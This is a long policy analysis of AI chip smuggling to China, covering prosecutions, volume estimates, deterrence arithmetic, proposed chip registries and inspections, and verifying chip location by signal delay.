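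Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). EconoTimes adds that he must testify if prosecutors ask him to, and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang and Shao remain at large.

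In a separate case, also unproven, Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a more recent chip than the B200. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, 74 of the servers entered China. The Associated Press, in a story carried by PBS, reported that some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan that helped move eight of the servers. Prosecutors called the Nvidia employee, a manager, the "key figure", saying he had authorised the release of the chips. They want the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others.

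The cases against insiders are more worrying for anyone designing a tracking system than those against shell companies. A manufacturer can refuse to deal with an unknown estate agency in Florida, but it will find it much harder to guard against a senior executive who knows how the company approves orders and wants a particular order to go through.

Prosecutors can't count on winning. The five US cases reviewed by EconoTimes, with 14 defendants, included guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence.

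### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate is that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published it in June 2025 in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They extrapolated largely from press reports about individual smugglers and sales, and many of those reports depend on anonymous sources.

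Later estimates suggest that the trade grew. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the previous three months. That figure is a minimum based on what its reporters could document from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals. At the prices they found, $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000 chips.

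Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that China had acquired around 660,000 H100-equivalents through smuggling by the end of 2025, with a range from about 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure is also inferred from indirect evidence, and it isn't directly comparable with the 140,000 because it covers several years and measures computing power. One B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips would be smaller. Even the low end of Epoch's range is enough computing power to affect what Chinese developers can build.

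Court records provide a rough check on these estimates. Kovar reports that Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million in one transaction, or about $281,000 each. If each server held the usual eight accelerators, the price was about $35,000 per chip. The table applies this price to cases with a reported dollar value and assumes eight chips per server for the Taiwanese case.

| Case | What it counts | Approximate chips |
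|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 | 14,500 |
| California | $300 million of servers allegedly smuggled in 2023 and 2024 | 8,500 |
| Houston | $160 million of chips exported or attempted | 4,500 |
| Taiwan | 74 servers alleged to have entered China | 600 |
| Tampa | Chips allegedly exported | 400 |

The total is about 28,500 chips. The Super Micro number is probably a little high, since newer servers cost more, and the Houston number includes chips that Hsu never received. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives a total of about $974 million for the four American cases in the table, but its Tampa figure is for wire payments instead of hardware. If all $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case went to China, that customer alone would account for around 70,000 chips.

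The low end of the 2024 estimate is hard to believe given these numbers. EarthMade's receipts from Malaysia in the first ten months of 2024 would have bought about 5,000 chips. If the indictment is right, one dealer in a Los Angeles suburb accounted for half of the 10,000 that Grunewald and Fist considered the minimum for the whole country. The court records are much less useful for judging the high end, because they don't show how many smugglers remain uncaught.

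Authorities have stopped far fewer chips than they have traced afterwards. Investigators in the Houston case seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Even if none of that was cash, it would amount to about 1,400 chips. Investigators in the Tampa case stopped 50 H200s and ten supercomputers, which might have held another 80 chips. The total is under 1,600, or about 1% of the 140,000 chips estimated to have been smuggled in 2024. This comparison is rough because the seizures did not all take place in 2024 and agencies may not have announced every one. But the true share would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that nearly all smuggled chips arrive.

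### What a smuggled chip costs

The price of a banned chip in China indicates how hard it is to get. In June 2023, Reuters found sellers in Shenzhen asking about $20,000 for an A100, roughly double the usual price. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that a system with eight B200s sold in China for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $490,000), around 50% more than in the United States. The price had been above 4 million yuan in May 2025 but fell within about two months as more systems arrived.

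By 2025, Chinese buyers were paying 50% more than the American price for the newest hardware, and the price was falling. If US enforcement had made smuggling very difficult by then, they should have been paying several times the American price. This is limited evidence, because it rests on only two prices for different chips.

Only part of the 50% markup is profit, because it also has to cover the front company, brokers, shipping, storage and compensation for the risk of prison. Buyers lose the manufacturer's normal support, which presumably limits what they will pay. Several intermediaries may share the markup, so each might earn a fairly thin margin on a very large sum.

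US policy also affects the price of smuggled chips. Chinese companies that can buy H200s under licence or rent chips abroad have less reason to buy smuggled ones. Neither option helps a company that wants to own B200s, which are still off limits by default. The markup is therefore likely to last longest for the best chips, where a leak does the most damage to the controls.

### When enforcement deters

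A smuggler who cares only about money will go ahead if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Enforcement deters him when

p × L > G

where G is the profit from a successful shipment, p is the chance of getting caught, and L is everything he loses if he is caught, including that profit.

This example uses a shipment of 100 servers, each with eight B200s. The prices below are based on the Financial Times report, while the shipment size and costs are assumptions.

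| Item | Per server | 100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price in the United States | $325,000 | $32.5 million |
| Sale price in China | $490,000 | $49 million |
| Intermediaries, shipping and other costs (assumed) | $85,000 | $8.5 million |
| Smuggler's profit, G | $80,000 | $8 million |

Suppose first that the smuggler buys the servers with his own money and that the only penalty is losing them. L is then $32.5 million plus the $8 million profit, or $40.5 million. Smuggling stops paying when agents catch more than about 20% of shipments (p > 8 ÷ 40.5).

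If p is only 1%, as the comparison of seizures with estimated volume suggests, the smuggler's expected loss is about $400,000, against a profit of $8 million. At that rate, L would have to be $800 million to deter the smuggler.

The maximum civil penalty, taken here as twice the purchase price, adds $65 million to L and lowers the necessary chance of capture to about 8%, but only if the smuggler can pay it. Ganjei said that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", so a large fine on such a company would be mostly symbolic.

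The threat of seizure deters smuggling even less if the Chinese customer pays in advance, as the transfers from China in the Houston case suggest some do. The customer then bears the loss of the hardware, and the smuggler, who risks only his $8 million profit, will carry on unless seizure is certain. For the customer, a 1% chance of losing a $49 million shipment amounts to an extra cost of about $490,000, or 1%, which is small compared with a 50% markup.

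The threat of prison changes this for people whom US authorities can arrest. If a smuggler would pay $10 million to avoid the sentence he expects, and the customer has paid for the hardware, L is $18 million and the necessary p is about 44%. Many people would pay more than that to avoid several years in prison, and some would not smuggle at any price. However, a person in China may face almost no risk of a US prison. Shao is believed to be there, and his indictment will probably deter others in his position less than Hsu's conviction deters a dealer in Texas.

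The 1% used here is also the chance that agents seize a given chip, which is lower than the chance that they eventually catch the smuggler. Investigators can trace one shipment back to all the earlier ones. If each shipment has an independent 3% chance of exposing the scheme, a smuggler who sends 21, the minimum alleged in the Los Angeles case, has a 47% chance of exposure. By then the smuggler will have profited from the earlier shipments, so deterrence depends on whether the government can recover those profits.

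Established companies have far more to lose than smugglers do. Super Micro's shares fell about 12% in after-hours trading on news of the March indictment, according to Fortune (2026), though prosecutors had not charged the company. No single illicit order is worth that loss to a large manufacturer. But shareholders bear the loss, while an executive or salesperson may get credit for the sale. Penalties on companies therefore work best when they lead companies to watch their own staff.

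Raising p is probably a better use of effort than raising L. Maximum sentences are already long, and criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In the 100-server example, raising the chance of interception from 1% to 20% would require someone to notice the missing servers before the smuggler had been paid and the front company had closed, but it would not require new penalties.

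## Chip registries and the inspections that check them

Smuggling is hard to stop partly because nobody notices the missing servers until months later. To notice sooner, an inspector would need to compare the number of chips a site should hold, according to a chip registry, with the number counted in a physical inventory.

The database would not be especially large. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. There are roughly 20 million frontier chips in the world, compared with about 40 million licensed vehicles in Britain alone. The difficulty is keeping the entries accurate after the chips leave the factory.

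### What a registry would record

Registration would start at manufacture, with a unique identifier for each chip. Belfield suggests either a digital identifier or a physical one that the maker adds during production. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt large training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they prefer a cryptographic identifier built into the hardware or linked to its firmware. A chip with a secret key inside it can prove its identity by signing a message, and that signature is much harder to fake than a number on a label.

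Their registry would also record each chip's owner, location, declared use and transfers. The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 calls for records of the location, type and quantity of chips, any serial numbers, and the connections between chips. The connections show which chips form a cluster.

After that, the registry's accuracy depends on its updates. The published designs mostly cover sales and transfers, but a complete record would need at least six kinds of entry.

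| Event | What the holder reports | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Identifier and model | The packaging plant's output records |
| Sale | Buyer, date and declared use | A matching entry from the buyer |
| Move | Old and new sites | Shipping papers and a count on arrival |
| Repair | Failed chip, its replacement and the workshop | A matching entry from the workshop |
| Failure | The fault and where the chip is now | An inspection of the broken chip |
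| Destruction | Place, date and method | A certificate from an outside witness |

Repairs would probably generate the most paperwork. If 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip data centre failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day. The owner could report the removed chips as broken, though some might work after a repair.

Requiring both parties to report a transfer would catch many mistakes and some lies. If a dealer reports selling 500 chips and the buyer reports receiving 460, the regulator has a reason to call both of them. Dual reporting wouldn't catch a dealer and buyer who agreed to file the same false report. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that blockchain could help to track chips, but a tamper-proof ledger only stops people from altering old entries, so it wouldn't prevent them from recording a false transfer in the first place.

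The registry data would be very sensitive, since it would show competitors how much computing power a company had and show enemies where to attack a country's chips. MIRI says openly that its draft gathers chips into declared sites partly because other countries could more easily watch or attack them there in a crisis, which it expects to deter cheating. It also cites the 1991 START I arms treaty as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. A government that agreed to this for missiles might well refuse to disclose the locations of data centres that run its banks and hospitals.

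### How the published designs differ

The main designs were written for different purposes, and the differences between them mostly follow from that.

| Design | What it covers | Who keeps the records | How inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | New state-of-the-art chips | The United States and its allies | Random audits from factory to data centre |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | High-performance chips, from manufacture | Probably a new international body | Routine audits, surprise visits and automatic alerts |
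| Aarne and Petrie | Chips, data centres, factories and chip-making equipment | An international body | Random visits |
| MIRI | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and new production | A treaty body | Continuing access and challenge inspections |

Belfield wants to strengthen export controls first and build a treaty on them later. His registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would be quick to set up and cover a large share of the market, but it would leave out server makers like Super Micro and small dealers like EarthMade, where most known smuggling begins. Belfield intends resellers to report eventually too, and the registry would not work against smuggling until they did.

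Al Ramiah and colleagues would give the records to an international technical body, which might have no power over governments. The body would warn national regulators about suspicious entries, and the regulators would act on the warnings. Customs officers could seize unregistered chips, and suppliers could refuse firmware updates to companies that broke the rules. An automatic system would raise an alert if, for example, a chip registered to one laboratory reported activity from another region.

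Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, designed their registry around new hardware in which each accelerator would share a sealed enclosure with a small processor that could prove how people had used the chip. Inspectors would visit a random selection of these devices to confirm that the registered owner still controlled them and that nobody had tampered with them. They would also search for unregistered clusters, which they could not find by checking registered devices alone.

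MIRI's draft treaty is the strictest. Countries would have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the treaty body would have to approve each move. In the looser designs, a company reports a sale as it happens or afterwards, so a smuggler could be gone before anyone read the entry. MIRI's notice period would give inspectors time to watch the chips leave. The wait would be a nuisance for a data centre that sends out failed chips every day, though, so the treaty body would probably need a faster procedure for repairs.

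### Making the last recorded holder responsible

A registry can also help establish who is responsible when a chip is diverted. Belfield would assign responsibility to the latest holder in the chain of custody, an idea he takes from Cheng, whose 2024 evaluation for Convergence Analysis examined a US requirement to register chips and report transfers.

Making companies responsible for any chip they cannot account for could be a considerable improvement on a rule based on what a seller knew, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone had ignored warning signs. A seller would want a signed receipt from its buyer, and an honest buyer would count the chips before signing. Companies would do much of the checking themselves because an unexplained shortage would cost them money.

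The weakness is that the last recorded holder may be a shell company. Hao Global had almost no assets when prosecutors caught up with it, and many sellers would happily transfer their responsibility to a buyer like that. The regulator could make the seller pay if the buyer couldn't, or ask unfamiliar buyers for a refundable deposit. In the earlier example, a smuggler made $80,000 on a server that cost $325,000. If inspectors caught a missing server 95% of the time, a deposit of about $85,000 would cancel the expected profit. But legitimate start-ups would dislike tying up a quarter of the purchase price, and a Chinese customer that badly wanted the chips might pay the deposit for the smuggler.

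### Finding chips sold before the registry began

A new registry would miss every chip already sold unless its designers also planned a search for existing stock. Belfield is fairly unconcerned about this because chips go out of date within a few years, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying new ones, which would be registered. That is a good argument if the aim is to slow down a rival's best laboratories, but it is weak for a treaty with a low training limit, since old chips can still do work the treaty forbids.

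The design by Al Ramiah and colleagues also starts at manufacture. Refusing firmware updates to unregistered chips might persuade some owners of older chips to register them, though an owner with something to hide could go without the updates.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records and any existing government registers. They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies own most of the chips. They would also set the registration threshold low, since recording an extra chip takes less effort than finding it later. But they accept that a census could never prove that no secret government data centre exists, partly because a government could pressure companies to falsify their records.

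Koopmanschap and Barten could link about 78% of frontier chips to a named company using only public sources, and a regulator with access to private invoices should do better. But if a census found 90% of the 3.4 million chips with small or unknown owners, 340,000 would still be missing, which is enough to matter even for export controls. Many of the missing chips would presumably be smuggled ones, because the maker's records trace those only as far as a front company.

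MIRI's treaty draft has the most detailed plan. Owners would have to report every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Investigators would compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, interview the technicians who build data centres, and visit suspicious sites. Governments could buy chips from owners who didn't want to move them to a monitored site. They could also buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody repaired them.

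The plan starts with the largest clusters. Its deadlines closely match the time each size of cluster would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach the limit | Target for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed, so they are shorter than the five years calculated earlier for sixteen H100s working in 16-bit. The logic is sensible, because hardly any hidden cluster would have time to finish a forbidden run if the search stays on schedule. However, the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find everything above the 16-chip limit, and the more detailed plan evidently assumes they will miss that deadline.

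MIRI thinks clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, but those below 100 might be quite difficult. For the smallest clusters, it rates payments to owners, sting operations and black-market monitoring above sales records. Police use similar methods to find illegal guns, which is a reason not to expect too much of them. The Chinese government would also have to find smuggled chips, whose owners would have good reason to hide them.

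### The inventory equation

Once a site has an opening count, its expected stock follows from the registry:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − verified destructions

Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 chips in January. By the end of June it has received 2,000 more, shipped 500 to another site and destroyed 300 in front of an outside witness. Inspectors should find

10,000 + 2,000 − 500 − 300 = 11,200

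They count 11,150, so 50 are missing.

The gap is only 0.45% of the stock, and it may be innocent. A technician might have sent the chips for repair without recording it, or a delivery might have been 50 short. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for measurement error when they account for uranium in bulk, but chips can be counted and identified individually, so an inspector can ask for the identifiers of the 50 missing chips and expect the owner to explain each one. A gap of 50 chips is trivial for export controls, though it may matter for keeping chips from terrorists.

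The equation subtracts only verified destructions because an owner could otherwise account for 50 missing chips by reporting 350 destructions instead of 300. MIRI's draft therefore counts broken and surplus chips as working ones until the treaty body certifies their destruction.

An owner could divert chips without changing the total, for example by selling 50 H200s and putting 50 old A100s in their place, so inspectors need to compare individual identifiers and models as well as totals. A company with two sites could also show inspectors the same chips at both if the visits were far enough apart. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting related sites on the same day or by banning transfers until they have finished.

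### How many servers to check

Counting boxes is quick, but opening a server and testing its chips takes time. Inspectors would therefore test a random sample. If a site should have N servers, D of them are missing or fake, and inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one bad one is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every check comes up clean. For a large site, P is close to 1 − (1 − D/N)^n.

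If 105 of a site's 2,107 servers (5%) are fake, a single check has only a 5% chance of finding one. With 58 checks, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 95%.

| Missing or fake servers out of 2,107 | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1,054 (half) | 5 |
| 105 (5%) | 58 |
| 21 (1%) | about 280 |
| 3 | about 1,330 |
| 1 | 2,002 |

The number of checks needed to detect a large diversion depends mainly on the proportion of fakes and hardly at all on the size of the site. A data centre with 20,000 servers, 5% of them fake, would need 59 checks. Belfield is therefore right that random audits should be enough to expose the diversion of a frontier-sized cluster.

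Small diversions are harder to detect. Three servers with eight H100s each would exceed the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Inspectors would have to check almost two-thirds of the site to have a 95% chance of noticing that these servers were missing, so they may as well check all of it.

These figures assume that the inspectors choose which servers to check. They should draw the sample from the registry after they arrive, and the site's staff should then have to produce those machines. If the staff choose the servers, or can guess which aisle the inspectors will visit, these figures no longer hold.

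### The fake servers in the Super Micro case

The calculation also assumes that an inspector can recognise a fake. The number 2,107 comes from a real count, and US prosecutors allege that the people who did the counting could not recognise fakes.

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team checked on servers the company had sold to a customer in Southeast Asia and recorded 2,107 of them, according to EconoTimes. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspection after sending the real servers to China. The office released photographs of some replicas in a warehouse the customer had rented.

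Prosecutors say that the broker Willy Sun and others prepared some of the same replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection in December 2025 by moving serial-number labels onto them and repacking them in the manufacturer's boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit. EconoTimes reports that he is accused of posing as an assistant at the customer's law firm. Sun has pleaded guilty, but Wally Liaw denies the charges against him, which have yet to be tested in court.

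If the allegations are true, a larger sample would not have helped. The compliance team recorded more than two thousand servers and still didn't expose the scheme. If D of N servers are fake and each check recognises a fake with probability q, the chance of catching at least one in n checks is roughly 1 − (1 − qD/N)^n. When an inspector reads only the labels and the labels are convincing, q is zero, so the chance of catching a fake is zero however many servers are checked. If half of the 2,107 servers were replicas, switching on five at random would have given a 97% chance of finding one.

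An inspector should test working chips. One way is to disconnect a server from outside networks, start it and have each accelerator sign a fresh message with its built-in key. The inspector would check the signatures against the registry and run a short calculation to confirm that each chip runs as fast as its model should. If the server stayed connected, a fake could pass the tests on to a real machine elsewhere.

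Boxed servers are harder to test, but storing them that way should itself raise suspicion. At about $281,000 each, the price in the California case, 2,107 servers would be worth nearly $600 million, and few legitimate companies would leave so much fast-ageing equipment in a warehouse for long. If the customer claims the servers are running, the inspector can ask for the electricity bill. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the accelerators in 2,107 eight-chip servers would draw about 12 megawatts at full load, excluding cooling.

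The inspectors also need to be independent. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. BIS already bars the laboratories that test H200s before export to China from having a financial stake in the sale, and it could apply the same rule to people who count the chips afterwards.

### Announced and surprise visits

Announced visits are the easiest to arrange, because the right staff and paperwork will be ready and the inspector won't have to argue to get in, but they also make it easiest to deceive the inspector. According to EconoTimes, the alleged relabelling took place on the eve of the Commerce inspection, so the people responsible must have known about it. Announced visits still have some value if the inspector tests whether the hardware works, because borrowing two thousand real servers for a day is much harder than building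 two thousand imitations.

Repeated visits improve the odds of finding fakes. If 1% of servers are fake, checking 58 gives only about a 44% chance of finding one. Four such visits in a year raise the chance to about 90%, provided that inspectors draw a new sample each time and the fakes stay where they are. However, periodic visits can come too late. Super Micro's count took place about three months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025. Quarterly visits would have been too slow to stop those shipments, though they might have prevented the next ones.

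Random visits are better value for most purposes. If a regulator visits each site once a year on average, but at unpredictable times, an owner that has sold its servers risks an inspection every week and would have to keep fakes ready all year. Inspectors would waste some trips on locked buildings and absent managers, but a company's repeated failure to let them in would be useful information for the regulator.

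Surprise inspections are harder abroad because BIS officers need the host government's consent to enter, for example, a warehouse in Malaysia. MIRI's draft treaty provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles that leave in the meantime. That deadline should be short enough for a cluster of 10,000 chips, which nobody could remove unnoticed in a day. Vehicle searches matter more at small sites, because two or three servers would fit in a van.

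However, the procedure has a serious flaw. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. MIRI would also allow each country's intelligence services to look for violations independently, which would help to find suspicious sites but wouldn't get inspectors inside them.

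### Cameras and satellites

Security cameras can keep a chip count valid between inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech system that governments could set up immediately, in which inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure the chips stay there. After that, the inspectors need to examine only what goes in and out.

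Aarne and Petrie would have a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras, positioned so that the video revealed nothing about the computing work. They also suggest that chips log when they lose power and that owners be required to explain the gaps. A camera can show a technician carrying out a box but not what is in it, so somebody still has to inspect the box. Somebody also has to review the footage promptly. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded the alleged relabelling, but nobody reviewed the footage in time and the inspection went ahead. A camera network for chips would need to send its video straight to the inspectors.

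Satellites are useful for finding large undeclared sites. MIRI suggests that inspectors also visit aluminium smelters, since they use enough electricity to disguise a large data centre. But satellite images cannot show whether a building has 11,200 chips or 11,150.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres, but it also supports watching data centres. Doing both seems wise because a registry is good for showing that a known owner has lost some chips, and satellite images may show where a large number of them ended up.

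### How many inspectors this would take

BIS had few people for this kind of work in 2025. Its budget for the fiscal year, about $191 million, paid for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement, and one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The November 2026 licensing rule has presumably added to the workload in the region since then.

An inspection programme that only has to catch large diversions need not be expensive. If inspectors visited 1,000 sites twice a year, tested 58 servers per visit at half an hour each, and spent another four days per visit on travel and paperwork, each visit would take one person about eight working days. With 200 working days a year per inspector, the programme would need about 80 people. At $300,000 each, including travel, they would cost about $24 million a year, which is an eighth of BIS's 2025 budget and less than 0.03% of Nvidia's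 data-centre revenue in one quarter.

Catching very small diversions would cost far more. If every site had about 2,100 servers and inspectors had to detect three missing ones, they would need about 1,330 checks per visit. The same programme would then employ almost 900 people and cost around $260 million, more than the whole of BIS did in 2025. Testing many servers at once would reduce both figures, and inspectors could avoid most of the travel if they could reliably verify chips' locations remotely.

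## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The best-developed way to check a chip's location remotely is to send it a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be nearby. Computer scientists developed the idea largely to check whether cloud companies kept data in the countries they had promised. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applied it to chip smuggling.

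GPS would be more precise, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out. The signals are also easy to fake, and IAPS cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment.

### The exchange, step by step

The check needs landmark servers, which are ordinary computers at known places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic exchange:

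1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark.
2. The landmark sends a challenge, typically a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with a private key that no other chip has.
4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the verifier combines the results.

Because the challenge is new each time, the owner can't replay an old answer. Landmarks would repeat the exchange, perhaps 20 times, and keep the shortest time, since congestion can only delay replies.

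An accelerator doesn't normally handle internet traffic, so the server's main processor relays its messages. A design note with no named author, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, warns that this processor should only relay signed messages and must not be able to copy the accelerator's key. The accelerator also has to sign during the timed exchange. If the landmark checked the signature first and then timed simple pings, a processor in Singapore could answer the pings while the accelerator was in Shenzhen.

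### Turning time into distance

The chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is

D = v × (T − p) ÷ 2

where v is the signal's speed, T is the round-trip time and p is the time the chip spends processing the challenge. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, and the processing time is negligible. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so either figure rules it out.

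The verifier should subtract only the chip's shortest possible processing time. If it subtracts two milliseconds for signing but a cheater signs in one, the chip could be 150 km beyond the calculated limit.

The choice of speed matters more. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, but many honest owners would fail a test that assumed that speed, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. In IAPS's main example, the nearest landmark to a chip in Tokyo is in Osaka, and a message takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which barely rules out China. At vacuum speed, the limit is 1,400 km, which includes part of north-eastern China, so the honest owner in Tokyo comes under suspicion. IAPS thinks this might happen in more than half of cases. The blog post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* also reports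 frequent false alarms in its author's trial of the method.

If the Tokyo company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 milliseconds. The limit is then 4,848 km, so the verifier can no longer rule out China and should investigate.

Some routes are so indirect that the timing is useless. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. The remedy is to put landmarks close to the chips, preferably in data centres with direct connections. Chips near a border would need landmarks very close by. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local landmark within about a millisecond to show that it was not across the border.

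### Why an owner can add delay but not remove it

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show where the chip is.

This makes it much easier to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place than to find a missing one. If a chip must answer a signal from Singapore within 10 milliseconds, an owner who adds delay only makes it fail the test. But added delay can mislead a verifier who is trying to locate a missing chip. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which such attacks shifted a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

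A smuggler can't reduce a signal's delay below the physical minimum, but could reduce ordinary internet delays by leasing "dark fibre", meaning spare capacity in an existing cable, to avoid the usual detours and queues. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is affordable for anyone with a few thousand chips to hide. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, says attackers can only add delays, which is true only of the physical minimum.

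A smuggler can't use a fast line to beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum. The design note instead proposes calibrating each landmark using typical delays, which would reduce false alarms but could let a smuggler with a private line beat the limit. The verifier therefore has to weigh false alarms for honest owners against room for smugglers to cheat. More landmarks would ease this tradeoff, because a chip near a landmark can pass even a strict test.

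Attackers could also take over the landmarks. In one study cited by IAPS, manipulating a third of them moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would be especially vulnerable, but export enforcement doesn't require any there, because the check only has to show that the chips are outside China.

### What happens if someone copies the key

The response time shows how far away the answering device is, but only the signature shows that the device is the right chip. A smuggler who extracted the chip's key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, send the accelerator to Shenzhen, and pass every test. Without the key, the smuggler would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. That round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the reply would miss a 10-millisecond deadline.

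Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have such keys, which support "confidential computing", features that protect a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design these features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, who might be able to read the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 800 accelerators would have to do this 800 times, unless he found a flaw that exposed many keys at once. The work involved would probably deter a small dealer, but perhaps not a government.

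One response is to protect the key better. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection would make location checks much more trustworthy, but that would require new hardware.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. A random seed from the server changes the race, so an old result can't be reused. In tests on 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so 100% of the time.

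Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a smuggler who made the chip run the program just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 km if the signal travels through fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge that faster hardware settings could create such a margin. They haven't shown that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or travel. The method is promising for telling chips apart, but it is far from ready to replace keys in a timed test.

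### Trials and costs

Developers have demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports that the demonstration used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier could rent many of the servers it needs. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the H100 prototype as "rudimentary". Neither source gives a figure for the prototype's accuracy.

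In a later trial, reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented several GPUs and tested whether they were where the cloud provider said. They first measured delays between a machine in Bulgaria and 30 landmarks. The tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, too loose to distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik. They got much better results for two other machines by probing them from many more places with RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices. The table compares these results with those the design note reports from earlier experiments on ordinary networked computers.

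| What the researchers located | Landmarks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | 44 km |
| V100, an older Nvidia chip | 167 | 270 km |
| Computers in Europe | 80 | about 100 km |
| Computers in the United States | 450 | about 100 km |

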